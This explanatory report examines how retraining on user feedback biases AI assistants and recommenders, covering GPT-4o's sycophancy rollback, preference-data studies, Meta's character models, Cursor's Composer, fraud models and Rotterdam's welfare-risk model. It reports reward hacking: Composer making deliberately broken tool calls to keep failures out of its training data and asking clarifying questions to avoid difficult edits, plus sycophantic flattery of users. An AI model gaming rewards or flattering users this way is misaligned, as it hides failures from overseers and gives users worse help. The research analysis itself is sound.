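OpenAI trains its assistants on several reward signals, and their relative weights shape the result. The GPT‑4o update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and to the freshness of the model's data. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It adds that user ratings can favour agreeable answers and so probably amplified the sycophancy. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

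Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but small changes can combine to reverse the direction of training. Suppose the combined reward initially favours correcting a user over agreeing by 0.4 points, and each of three changes shifts it by 0.15 points towards agreement. Any one change leaves correction ahead, but all three put agreement ahead by 0.05. These numbers are illustrative, since OpenAI did not publish its reward weights.

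OpenAI had several chances to catch the problem. Its offline evaluations, which run a model on stored test prompts, generally looked good, and users in a small A/B test seemed to like the new model. But OpenAI judges A/B tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so it was checking the update against much the same signal that it had just added to training. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style. None explicitly named sycophancy, and the release process had no test for it. OpenAI gave the favourable results more weight than the testers' concerns and released the update.

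It then promised several changes:

- Problems such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality could block a launch, even when A/B tests looked good.
- Sycophancy tests would become part of the release process.
- Hands-on testing would carry more weight, and some users could opt in to try a model before its release.
- The company would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

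In its first statement, OpenAI also said that it was revising its use of feedback to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction.

This case is weaker evidence about preference logs than Meta's experiment, because OpenAI changed several things at once, called its explanation an early assessment and published no sycophancy rates from before or after the update. The case does show that a company can train a model on user ratings, test it on users and still release a version that it withdraws within days.

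### Do people reward flattery?

A simple explanation of both cases is that people like assistants that agree with them, and training teaches assistants to agree. Early evidence for this was mixed. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) studied 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, a public preference dataset from the AI company Anthropic. They had GPT-4 compare the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and agreement with the user's beliefs, and used these comparisons to predict which answer people had chosen.

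Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of which answer was preferred. But no single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points, and truthful answers had an advantage too. The analysis did not separate users who were right from users who were wrong, so some of the preference for agreement may have been sensible.

A second test by Sharma and colleagues focused on users who were wrong, using 266 common misconceptions and the reward model behind Claude 2, one of Anthropic's early assistants. The reward model scored a persuasive sycophantic answer higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction with an explanation usually scored higher than the sycophantic answer, but for the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer still scored higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers also tended to prefer the explained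 correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The sycophantic answers were unusually strong, each being the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts, so people and reward models were partly rewarding good writing.

Optimising against this reward model had mixed effects on sycophancy. The assistant became less likely to repeat a user's mistake, such as attributing a poem to the wrong poet, with best-of-$N$ selection, but more likely to do so during reinforcement learning. The starting models and prompts differed, so the two results don't contradict each other, but they make it hard to generalise about how the preference data affect sycophancy.

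*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a Meta study, examined HH-RLHF again, along with two other datasets. A language model identified the claims in each user's message, judged whether they were valid, and rated each answer's agreement on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. The table compares the preferred answers with the alternatives. Each gap is the share of pairs in which the preferred answer was more agreeable minus the share in which it was less agreeable, in percentage points.

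| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose | Crowdworkers asked to pick the more helpful answer | Users of an open website that compares models | Annotators in five countries |
| Preferred answer more agreeable | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| Preferred answer less agreeable | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| Overall gap | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Gap for valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
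| Gap for invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

The preference for agreement is real but modest, and in HH-RLHF it is much stronger for valid factual claims than for invalid moral ones. That fits the earlier finding, and a general taste for flattery isn't needed to explain it. The Chatbot Arena result is more worrying because voters there strongly preferred agreement with invalid moral claims. Those voters are ordinary users, so this dataset is the closest of the three to an assistant's own preference log.

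The user's attitude mattered too. When Chatbot Arena users made an invalid claim but seemed open to criticism, the preferred answers were slightly less agreeable than the alternatives, by 3.5 points. Results also varied within a dataset. Community Alignment's American annotators preferred more agreeable answers to invalid factual claims, with a gap of 10.1 points, although that figure comes from only 375 comparisons. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that the results depend heavily on whom a company asks, which examples it shows them and how it words the question.

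They also counted answers that agreed inappropriately, failing to challenge a claim that needed correcting. Preferred answers did this only 0.1 to 2.3 points more often than rejected ones, which they take as evidence against the simple explanation. But these gaps are small partly because the two answers in a pair usually had the same label. Only pairs with different labels affect the reward gap, and their figures imply that in those pairs people chose the inappropriately agreeable answer 58% of the time in HH-RLHF, 55% in Chatbot Arena and 50% in Community Alignment.

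If the 58% preference held in every mixed pair, the reward-gap theorem implies that one round of training at $\alpha=1$ would multiply the odds of inappropriate agreement by about 1.4. So the HH-RLHF data could still produce noticeable sycophancy, especially over several rounds, whereas the Community Alignment data would have almost no effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues audited the labels but did not train models on them, so nobody has tested this prediction.

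Some of the preference for agreement also reflects a reasonable dislike of mistaken criticism. In all three datasets, the preferred answers were less likely to strongly challenge a valid claim. The difference was 4.1 points in Chatbot Arena, about twice the gap for inappropriate agreement. A company that penalised all agreement would risk losing useful information about mistaken criticism.

All these figures depend on an automated grader. It matched the majority of three human judges on 92% of 299 test items, but different graders did not agree closely on the preference data, where the default grader marked 42% of answers as inappropriately agreeable and another marked 31%. The overall gaps were in the same direction under the alternative graders, so their direction is more reliable than their exact size.

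Ratings from everyday use can also favour conversations that may be bad for the user. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined conversations with the potential to disempower people, broadly by weakening their judgement or control. Thumbs-up made up a larger share of ratings in conversations with moderate or severe potential than in conversations overall. This doesn't show that users liked the disempowering part, since people who discuss personal problems may rate more generously in general. A reward model trained on those ratings could still learn the association, as Meta's did with goodbyes.

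Besides preference data, an assistant's stored memories of a user can also increase sycophancy. OpenAI had noticed this happening sometimes, though it lacked evidence of a broad effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested something similar by giving 14 models a one-paragraph profile of an invented user just before that user's message. Inappropriate agreement rose by 7 percentage points on average, and from about 28% to 46% for GPT-4o. The models were not retrained, so an assistant can become more agreeable as it accumulates information about someone, even if its preference log is perfectly balanced. The invented profiles were clearer and more relevant than most real memories, so the effect in ordinary use is probably smaller.

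### Assistants that companies retrain repeatedly

Meta's heart experiment and the GPT-4o update each show only one round of retraining. Nobody then retrained on the reactions to the new model and measured the bias again. More recent reports follow assistants through repeated retraining, but none was designed to isolate the effect of the feedback loop.

The longest record comes from Meta's AI characters, which people create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) describe 15 successive versions, eight of which Meta deployed after the public launch in July 2024. For each version, they sampled recent conversations, updated the reward models, trained the assistant and ran a seven-day A/B test. Seven of the eight deployed versions increased engagement.

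The twelfth version was the exception. On conversations from real users, the reward model scored the twelfth version's answers higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time, above the usual 50 to 65%, but on conversations from internal testers it did so only 43.7% of the time. In the live test, engagement per active user fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues concluded that training had exploited errors in the reward model, and they now treat a win rate above 65% as a warning.

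Over the 15 versions, the share of replies with a positive tone rose from about 45% to 60%. Emojis also became much more common, peaking around versions 11 and 12. The team then revised its instructions to annotators and its mix of training data. People made this correction after seeing the problem, although Nie and colleagues present the process as self-correcting. The correction was also partial, since by their figures the share of replies with emojis was still more than three times as high in the last version as in the first.

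They count the more positive tone as an improvement, and it may be one, but they report no measure of sycophancy, so some of that positivity could be undeserved praise. Their A/B tests compared each new version with the one in use, and they kept no group of users on an assistant trained without user data. Their results therefore show that traits drifted over many rounds, but not how much of the drift the feedback loop caused.

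Meta's process also has several features that should limit amplification. Each version began from the same public Llama model, so weights did not carry over from one version to the next. Trained annotators supplied the main preference data. User signals, such as a thumbs-up or a decision to continue chatting, only helped select training examples. The team also excluded pairs of answers that differed too much in length or number of emojis, to stop the reward model from learning such shortcuts.

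The team sometimes had to add data to fix a specific bias. The reward model favoured English replies even when users wrote in Hindi, and the assistant often replied in the wrong language. Adding preference pairs and training examples cut this failure from 75% to 1.5% on a difficult test set. The assistant also tended to copy patterns in its prompts, which included its own earlier replies. After the team removed overused phrases such as "OMG" from the training data and logged prompts, repetitive phrases in live traffic fell by 60%.

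Meta's preference data also went out of date quickly. A reward model trained on data up to late September 2024 identified the preferred answer in 72.5% of stored conversations from its latest batch, but in only 57.2% from the October batch. For annotators' live chats with the characters, its accuracy on the October batch was 50.3%, about the same as guessing. The assistant, its users and the annotators' questions were all changing, so the drop has no single cause. Still, the drop means that the simple mathematical case, where every round has the same reward gap, describes this system poorly.

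### Retraining every five hours

The coding tool Cursor works on a much shorter cycle. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the company can retrain its assistant, Composer, on users' responses and redeploy it as often as every five hours. The training method works best on data from the current model, so Cursor needs fresh data after each update. For its earlier autocomplete system, Cursor reported that deploying a new version and collecting data for the next step took 1.5 to 2 hours.

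In A/B tests, Composer's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. But the loop also exposed two loopholes in the reward.

The first resulted from missing data. Composer uses tools to read files and run commands, and the developers originally discarded any example in which it called a tool incorrectly. Composer learned to make a broken call when it was likely to fail at a task, because the failure then didn't count against it. This is a severe form of selective labels, in which the model learns to control which of its mistakes enter its training data. The developers fixed the problem by keeping broken calls as negative examples.

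The second loophole was that Composer could ask a clarifying question to avoid a lower reward for a poor edit, since part of the reward depended on edit quality. Composer began to ask questions instead of making difficult edits, and the share of responses with edits fell sharply until the developers noticed the problem through monitoring and changed the reward. This is probably the clearest published example of a live assistant drifting in one direction over successive retrainings, although the drift was caused by the reward formula and not by a bias in users' tastes.

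Jackson and colleagues argue that such exploits are harder to sustain with real users than in simulations, because real users notice when an assistant fails to help them. This is plausible for code, where someone usually finds out whether an edit works, but much less so for flattery, because a user may never learn that a belief the assistant confirmed was false.

### Goblins in successive GPT-5 models

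A year after the GPT-4o rollback, OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reported that its models' bias toward mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in metaphors had grown over several releases. The use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after GPT-5.1 launched. It rose again with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI traced much of the word's use to an optional "Nerdy" personality. That personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, which works out to about 78 times the rate in other responses.

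OpenAI had trained the Nerdy personality with a reward for playful language. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, this reward gave higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins than to other answers to the same problems. Mentions of goblins then spread to responses generated without that personality. OpenAI describes a loop in which models mentioned goblins more often, developers reused some of those outputs as training examples, and later models became even more likely to mention them. OpenAI also found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the training examples for GPT-5.5.

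OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and mentions of the creatures dropped. GPT-5.5 never offered that personality, yet it mentioned them more often than GPT-5.4 had. This suggests that the habit had entered the shared training data, but doesn't prove it. GPT-5.5's training began before OpenAI found the cause, so the original reward may also have contributed. OpenAI has since removed that reward and filtered creature words out of its training data.

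This loop is relevant to preference logs, even though user ratings did not start it, because it shows how a rewarded habit can outlast the reward. If, after a release, OpenAI had detected and removed a reward that encouraged flattery, flattering answers could likewise have remained in the examples for the next model.

### Do users' messages become less varied?

Assistants may also change the people who supply the feedback. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025), Qiu, He and colleagues propose that an assistant learns its users' beliefs, repeats them with apparent authority and then learns them again from users who have become more confident in them. This is what Pagan and colleagues call an individual loop, except that it involves a whole population instead of one person.

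Their mathematical version has one assistant and $N-1$ users, all trying to estimate the same quantity. Users combine their own observations with the assistant's estimate, which they treat as independent evidence even though it already includes their views. Let $\lambda_1$ be the weight that the assistant gives to each user's belief and $\lambda_2$ the weight that each user gives to the assistant's. If

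$$(N-1)\lambda_1\lambda_2>1,$$

double counting outweighs new observations, and the group's shared belief does not converge to the truth. With 100 users, weights slightly above 0.1 are enough. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people may give each individual's opinion less weight in a larger group, so the condition does not automatically hold for an assistant with millions of users.

Qiu and colleagues then looked for falling diversity in WildChat, a public collection of conversations from a website that gave people access to OpenAI's models. It contains 837,989 conversations with 167,062 users over a year. They extracted the concepts in users' messages, focused on those related to morality, politics or religion, and arranged all the concepts in a tree. Their main measure of diversity runs from 0, when all the concepts are identical, to 1, when they are unrelated.

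If new versions accelerate the loss of diversity, the trend in diversity should turn downwards when the website switches to a new version. The main measure showed a statistically significant downward turn at all three switches with enough data. The results were less consistent for the last GPT-3.5 switch, where several other measures showed no clear change and one pointed towards greater diversity.

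Overall, diversity on moral, political and religious topics fell among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users. Qiu and colleagues also followed the most active 1% of users, controlling for differences between them. New versions were associated with lower diversity in all six of these analyses, but only two of the results were statistically significant.

The study measures the variety of people's messages, which is different from bias in an assistant. Variety can fall without the messages becoming less accurate, and it can fall because people have found the tasks that an assistant does well. The analysis assumes that OpenAI trained the new versions on recent conversations similar to those in WildChat, which outsiders can't check. A new version also differs from the old one in many ways besides its training data, any of which could change what people ask.

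Qiu and colleagues call their evidence early-stage and are not certain why diversity drops after a switch. They suggest that companies with their own chatbots run longer randomised tests. A company could, for instance, keep a random group of users on an older version for several releases and compare their messages with everyone else's.

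## Field experiments on recommenders

Platforms routinely assign users at random to different recommenders, so some of the simulations' predictions can be checked against real behaviour. Few of these tests are published, and most published ones compare two ranking methods over a few weeks. They show how a ranking method affects people's choices, but not what happens as the method learns from those choices. Only one of the experiments below isolated the effect of that learning.

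### Eight copies of one music market

The oldest of these experiments had no learning algorithm. Salganik, Dodds and Watts built Music Lab, a website where 14,341 people could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download the ones they liked (*Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, 2006). Some participants saw only the names of the bands and songs. The others also saw how often earlier participants had downloaded each song. The site randomly assigned each person in this second group to one of eight "worlds", which kept separate download counts starting at zero.

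A real platform has only one history, so nobody can rerun it to see whether its biggest hit would succeed again. Music Lab offered the same songs to eight interchangeable groups, each of which saw its own download counts. Downloads were more unequal across songs in all eight groups than in a group that saw no counts. A song's share of downloads also varied more among the eight groups than between random halves of the group without counts.

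Salganik and colleagues measured a song's quality by its popularity in that independent group. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. Popularity therefore reflected some quality and a good deal of luck. The urn with equal fraud rates is the extreme case, in which only luck and the starting counts determine the outcome.

They ran the experiment twice. In the first, every participant saw the songs in a random order, so the download counts alone made the difference. In the second, the site listed the songs in a single column with the most downloaded at the top, and both inequality and unpredictability rose further. This layout, updated after every download, is close to the MostPopular recommender in the film simulation. The additional effect could have come from the songs' positions, from the ranking as a sign of other people's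 approval, or from both.

The participants came mostly from a website for teenagers, could take part only once and chose from a very short list. Salganik and colleagues expected social influence to be stronger in real markets, where advertising and reviews add to it.

### Broader choices in a narrower market

A recommender can concentrate demand even when users see no download counts. In *How Do Recommender Systems Affect Sales Diversity?*, Lee and Hosanagar (2017) analysed a two-week test in August 2013 on the Canadian website of a large North American retailer, covering 1,138,238 users and 82,290 products. About one visitor in ten saw a panel of items that people had viewed along with the current one, another one in ten saw a panel based on purchases, and the rest saw neither. Both panels used collaborative filtering, which bases recommendations on other customers' behaviour rather than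 on product descriptions.

Lee and Hosanagar measured concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all products sell equally and approaches 1 when a few take nearly all the sales. They applied it mainly to narrow subcategories, such as speakers or desktop computers. Sales were more concentrated with either panel than without one, and the purchase-based panel had the larger effect. Among home and pet products, for example, it raised the coefficient from 0.68 to 0.80. The purchase-based panel produced a statistically significant increase in seven of the 16 main product categories, and the other panel did so in four. Neither significantly reduced concentration in any category.

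The diversity of each person's purchases showed no consistent change, partly because most buyers bought only one item. But a comparison of which subcategories shared buyers suggests that people were shopping more widely.

| Measure | No panel | Purchase-based panel |
|---|---|---|
| Top subcategory's share of sales | 2.2% | 5.6% |
| Top five subcategories' share of sales | 10.0% | 14.5% |
| Other subcategories that shared a buyer with a top-five subcategory, on average | 36 | 52 |
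| Items bought per buyer | 2.44 | 2.56 |

Customers can each buy from a wider range of genres while total sales become more concentrated, if they all add the same genre. Suppose ten customers each buy one film, each from a different genre, so every genre has 10% of sales. A recommender then leads the nine who did not buy a comedy to add one. Those nine now buy from two genres instead of one, but comedy's share has risen from 10% to 53%. The retailer's film sales showed a similar pattern. Comedy led among customers who saw the purchase-based panel, with a share 11 percentage points higher than that of action, the leading genre among customers without a panel.

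In this example, the other genres sell as many films as before but lose market share. The retailer's niche products sold more than before and lost share only because popular products gained more. Whether such a recommender helps a small producer depends on whether the producer needs sales or prominence.

The retailer's system recomputed its recommendations every three days, so it went through four or five retraining rounds during the test. However, it learned from the behaviour of everyone on the site, and more than three quarters of the users in the data saw no panel, so the recommendations could have had only a limited influence on their own training data. Lee and Hosanagar describe the result as a rich-get-richer effect, but they compared totals for the full two weeks and did not track concentration from one round to the next. Their experiment is good evidence that collaborative filtering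 gives popular products an initial advantage, but weaker evidence that this advantage grows with each round of retraining.

### What ordinary A/B tests miss

If a feedback loop deprives unfamiliar items of data, a platform could counter it by deliberately showing some of them. This exploration usually reduces engagement at first, and its benefits appear later. Su, Wang and colleagues studied it on a Google short-video platform with billions of users in *Long-Term Value of Exploration* (2023). They point out that an ordinary A/B test misses two of the main benefits.

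An experiment that compares two groups of users can understate the effect of exploration if both groups draw on the same catalogue. Suppose the exploring version of a recommender gives an unknown video its first thousand viewers, and the video becomes popular. The ordinary recommender then starts showing it to the comparison group as well. The measured difference between the groups is small, although exploration has changed what people watch across the whole platform.

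The second problem is that both versions normally learn from one pooled log, so the comparison model also learns from the clicks that exploration produced. A test group also often contains only a few per cent of users, which is too few to change the pooled log much. The exploring version therefore bears the losses from exploration, while the data it gathers either helps both models or is too sparse to help either.

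To measure the effect on the catalogue, Su and colleagues split the videos as well as the users. Users in each group could see only that group's videos. The two splits have to be in proportion, so they paired 5% of users with 5% of videos. If 5% of users explored the entire catalogue, each video would get only about a twentieth of the exploration it would get after a full launch.

The exploring version reserved some slots for new or little-watched videos, and the comparison version reserved none. A video was no longer eligible for these slots after a set number of positive reactions. Su and colleagues counted only later reactions, when the video had to compete through the ordinary recommender.

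Over three months, about 50% more videos passed each of the high thresholds, which ranged from 10,000 to 10 million positive reactions. The increase was 119% for the lower threshold of 100 reactions within a week. This is strong evidence that many of the neglected videos had lacked exposure rather than appeal. The gap widened over time, which the researchers attribute to creators in the exploring group making more videos that found an audience. This sampling loop favours newcomers, because better prospects change who supplies videos.

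A larger catalogue is useful only if people like what is in it. In a separate four-week test, Su and colleagues hid a random part of the catalogue from each user in one group. The number of satisfied daily users fell roughly in proportion to the loss of videos that could find an audience, and the decline grew over time. They infer that enlarging the catalogue should increase the number of satisfied users. The inference is reasonable, but they acknowledge that the relationship may hold only within a limited range and that the benefit may level off.

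### Two models with separate logs

An appendix to the same paper describes the closest thing to a direct field test of the loop. One group of users received recommendations from a ranker that sometimes favoured videos whose predicted appeal was uncertain, and another group received them from the ordinary ranker. The engineers trained a separate model on each group's log. They then ran both models in the same ordinary system, without exploration, on further groups of users, so any difference in the results had to come from the training data.

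The model trained on the exploratory log made less uncertain predictions and had more satisfied users than the model trained only on its own top recommendations. Its advantage kept growing over three months of training.

This change occurred over successive retraining rounds, which none of the other experiments isolates. But Su and colleagues measured uncertainty and satisfaction, not whether the ordinary model increasingly favoured popular videos. The result confirms that a recommender's selections affect the quality of later versions, but does not show whether bias amplification was the reason.

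### A test that picks the wrong winner

When the algorithms in an A/B test share data, the test can hide a benefit or distort the comparison in other ways. Brennan, Cong and colleagues (2023), in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*, call this error symbiosis bias, because each algorithm performs differently when it can learn from the other's data. They argue that a good test should let each algorithm learn only from the data it generates, since that feedback loop is part of what the company wants to measure.

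Brennan and colleagues looked for the error in a live test that a large platform had randomised by country. In the treated countries, the recommender gave extra exposure to recently published content. Engagement with recent content also rose in the untreated countries, most of all where viewing had previously overlapped with that in the treated countries. One would expect this if the shared model had learned which new items were appealing and had begun recommending them elsewhere. But similar countries may also pick up trends from one another directly, and the researchers say that their field evidence is not fully rigorous.

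*Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (Li, Wang and Wang, 2025) shows mathematically when the error reverses the outcome of a test. As a simple example, film A pleases 60% of viewers and film B pleases 50%. A "greedy" recommender tries each film once and from then on always shows the one with the better record. With probability 0.4 × 0.5, or 20%, the first viewer of A dislikes it and the first viewer of B likes it. A's record is then zero out of one, and because B's success rate can never fall to zero, the recommender never shows A again. For as long as it runs, it satisfies ten fewer viewers in every hundred than it would by showing A.

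Suppose a company runs an A/B test between the greedy recommender and one that occasionally tries both films, with both learning from a shared log. The exploring recommender's trials soon reveal that film A is better, and the greedy one switches to it. The greedy recommender now shows film A every time, while the other still shows film B to some viewers. The greedy recommender therefore wins the test, and the company launches it to everyone. Without the other recommender's trials in the log, it can get stuck again whenever new films arrive.

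Li and colleagues prove that the comparison ranks the worse algorithm higher in cases like this, where it is worse because it explores too little. If it is worse because it explores too much, the test still identifies the better algorithm. They suggest tracking overall performance as the company moves more users to the apparent winner. If performance falls, the original comparison was probably misleading. This matters for bias because a shared log makes a recommender that favours its early successes look better than it is.

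Each way of preventing the contamination has a drawback. Keeping separate logs gives both models less training data, which can worsen one model's performance more than the other's, especially when the groups differ in size. Splitting the catalogue also leaves each group with fewer items. Randomising by country or by clusters of similar users avoids both problems, but some data still leaks between clusters and the estimates are less precise. In simulations by Brennan and colleagues, all three designs reduced the error of the ordinary test, which in the worst cases overstated how often users accepted an algorithm's recommendations by a factor of nearly ten.

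### Two hundred viewers for every new video

Kwai, a short-video app with more than 100 million users, has tested a second recommender to help new creators. *Creator-Side Recommender System* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes how it looks for 200 users who are likely to respond to each newly uploaded video. The engineers emphasise likes and comments over watch time, because creators can see those but not watch time. The second recommender controls 2% of all exposure, and the usual one controls the rest.

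Like the Google researchers, they split users and creators together. In a seven-day test, the first version increased the number of new videos that reached 1,000 views by 11.7% and the number that reached 10,000 by 8.4%, compared with a system that already gave priority to new videos with little exposure. Four later versions each added more, and if the gains compound, the total is about 25% at both thresholds. In a longer test, the number of creators who posted on a given day rose gradually and was 2.9% higher after 21 days. The company's measures of user satisfaction did not fall.

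The second recommender supplies only 200 viewers, so a video that reaches 1,000 must get most of them from the ordinary recommender. A little early exposure produced data that led to more exposure. The same feedback loop makes popular items more popular, but here it was started deliberately for videos that would otherwise have remained unseen. Chen, Wang and colleagues tested changes to the ranking system over one to three weeks, during which its models could learn from the new responses. They did not separate the effect of that learning from the effect of the initial 200 viewers.

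### When a better recommender spreads attention

*Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent experiment, whose results run against the usual concern. The experiment covered 8,559,252 Netflix subscribers over 60 days in early 2025. One group kept the recommendation system as it stood at the start, while the other received every improvement Netflix released during the test. Recommendations account for about 80% of viewing on Netflix, so changing them can have a large effect on what people watch.

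The improvements increased total viewing and shifted it from the most popular titles towards moderately popular ones, with little change for the most obscure. Aridor and colleagues, all of whom worked at Netflix, explain this with a model in which a recommender falls back on a popular title when it can't predict what a user would like best. A better algorithm can identify a good match from less data, so it falls back on popular titles less often. Moderately popular titles benefit most because they have enough viewers to learn from and were not already reaching everyone who would enjoy them. Obscure titles still have too little data, which is another case of the selective-labels problem.

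The experiment compares an older system with a steadily improved one, but does not measure whether either system's own bias grows over successive rounds of retraining. Most subscribers stayed on the improved system throughout, so the test also cannot show how viewing would have changed if the whole platform had kept the old one. It does show that recommendations do not inevitably concentrate viewing.

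The measured effect of personalised recommendations also depends on what they are compared with. In an earlier podcast experiment at Spotify, which Aridor and colleagues cite, personalised recommendations increased the variety of podcasts that users heard in total but made each person's own listening less varied. This is nearly the reverse of the retail result, but the comparison groups differed. Spotify's comparison group saw the podcasts most popular with people of their age and sex, whereas the retailer's saw no recommendations. Personalisation can spread demand more widely than a list of popular items does and still concentrate it more than showing no recommendations.

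Concentration on popular items is a bias only when it goes beyond what users' tastes warrant. Klimashevskaia, Jannach and colleagues (2024), in *A survey on popularity bias in recommender systems*, note that an item may be popular because it is better, cheaper or more broadly appealing than the alternatives. They add that popular recommendations can help a new user whose tastes the system doesn't know yet, and that a list of only obscure items can put people off. None of the commercial experiments had an independent measure of users' tastes. Music Lab came closest because it included a group of listeners who saw no counts.

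### Where the field results and simulations agree and part

Predictions and experiments agree most closely for older forms of collaborative filtering. Fleder and Hosanagar (2009), in *Blockbuster Culture's Next Rise or Fall*, used a mathematical model and simulations to predict that these systems could reduce the diversity of total sales while increasing the diversity of each person's purchases. The retail experiment later confirmed the drop in total diversity and found some support for the individual increase. Google's results also fit the simulations by Jiang and colleagues, in which a steady supply of new items did the most to prevent interests from narrowing.

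The clearest disagreement may be due to the age of the algorithms. The film simulation and the one by Chaney and colleagues both relied partly on matrix factorisation, and Netflix's current system behaves differently. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) estimates that replacing that system with matrix factorisation would make viewing 37.5% more concentrated, and ranking by popularity would make it 42.5% more concentrated. These estimates come from a model of users' choices, not a randomised test. They also depend on a measure that gives extra weight to the most-watched titles. The Gini coefficient, which covers the whole catalogue, would change by about 1% or less in both cases.

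The field experiments provide much less evidence about growth over time. No live test has yet followed a measure like Chaney and colleagues' excess similarity through many retraining rounds with separate logs. Comparing two groups at the end of a test is a poor substitute because it would miss a decline that both groups share, such as the drop in individual variety that Barlacchi and colleagues simulated.

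These experiments also do not settle whether real users drift towards the majority's tastes, as women's film profiles did in simulation. They group items by popularity or newness, and a platform could recommend a wider range of items by both measures while still serving a minority of its users badly.

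## Records and audits of fraud models

A video platform can randomly assign millions of users to different recommenders. Banks and benefits offices rarely publish anything comparable about their fraud models, so outsiders rely mostly on leaked files, official assessments and answers to parliament. These records can show that a model treats groups unequally at one point in time, or that its choices feed into its later training data, which could create a feedback loop. None of the public cases described here includes records that track the same bias through several retraining rounds, which would be needed to show amplification.

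### What a payment log leaves out

When a bank approves a card payment and the customer later disputes it, the bank learns that the payment was probably fraudulent. If nobody complains, the bank usually treats it as honest. When the bank blocks a payment, no money moves, so the customer has nothing to dispute. Unless someone reaches the cardholder, the bank never finds out whether it stopped a fraud or a legitimate purchase.

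Suppose a model scores 10,000 attempted payments at foreign electronics shops, 200 of which are fraudulent. It blocks the 1,000 with the highest scores, of which 100 are fraudulent and 900 are honest. If customers report every fraud that gets through, the fraud rate in the next training set depends on how the developers record the blocked payments.

| Treatment of blocked payments | Frauds recorded | Payments recorded | Apparent fraud rate |
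|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded as fraud | 1,100 | 10,000 | 11% |
| Left out | 100 | 9,000 | 1.1% |
| Recorded as honest | 100 | 10,000 | 1% |
| Truth | 200 | 10,000 | 2% |

Recording blocked payments as fraud can start a runaway loop. The next model learns a fraud rate more than five times too high and blocks more of these payments, which are then recorded as fraud too. The other two treatments make the payments look safer than they are. The next model then lets more of them through, customers report the additional frauds, and the estimate rises again. These frauds are expensive for the bank, but the error does not compound.

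### Investigated alerts and late customer reports

Banks also get labels from investigators, who contact cardholders about suspicious payments. Andrea Dal Pozzolo and colleagues studied this arrangement in 2015. Investigators can check only a small number of alerts a day. Their findings come back quickly but cover only the payments that the current model ranked riskiest. For everything else, the bank waits several days or longer for customers to notice a payment they didn't make. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) cites the 2015 work on the difficulty of keeping a fraud model current when its labels arrive late.

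Dal Pozzolo and colleagues found that a bank should not simply pool the two sources. They trained one model on investigators' findings and another on the delayed labels, then combined the results. On real card payments, this gave investigators more precise alerts. *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2018) uses the same design. If $F_t(x)$ is the fraud probability from the feedback model and $D_t(x)$ the one from the delayed model, a payment's score is a weighted average,

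$$w\,F_t(x)+(1-w)\,D_t(x),$$

with $w$ between 0 and 1. A simple count suggests why pooling works badly. A bank that handles 100,000 payments a day and investigates 100 of them collects 700 findings in a week, against 700,000 payments that eventually get a label from customers' reports or silence. In a pooled dataset, the 700 findings would hardly register, although they are the most recent information the bank has.

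The weight $w$ also determines how much the score depends on the system's own earlier selections. If $w$ were 1, the score would depend only on payments that previous versions had flagged. The customers' reports limit this dependence, much as independent reports do in the urn model.

They are only partly independent, though. Customers can't report a fraud that the bank blocked, and *On some studies of Fraud Detection Pipeline and related issues* (2022) points out that some people rarely check their statements. If one group of customers checks less often than another, fraud against that group will look rarer than it is.

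Delayed labels make the problem worse. In consumer credit, they can take 12 to 36 months to arrive, according to *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*. A lender that retrains every year could therefore launch one to three more versions before it knew how the first version's loans had performed. In the meantime, it could see whether its applicants had changed, but not whether applicants with the same characteristics had become riskier.

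Welfare offices have a harder time detecting fraud than card issuers do, because cardholders can spot a stranger's charges on their statements but not a stranger's benefit claims. The public can send in tips, but for most claims the office learns the truth only if it checks.

### Rotterdam

Rotterdam pays welfare benefits to about 30,000 people. In 2017 it began ranking them for investigation with a machine-learning model built by the consulting firm Accenture. The city took over development in 2018 and suspended the model in 2021 after outside criticism. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, and the magazine *WIRED* later obtained the model and its training data, and published their analysis in 2023.

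The training data covered 12,707 people the city had already investigated. The model used 315 inputs, including age, gender, skill in Dutch and caseworkers' subjective judgements. When the journalists tested it, they found that being a woman, having children or speaking poor Dutch tended to raise a person's score.

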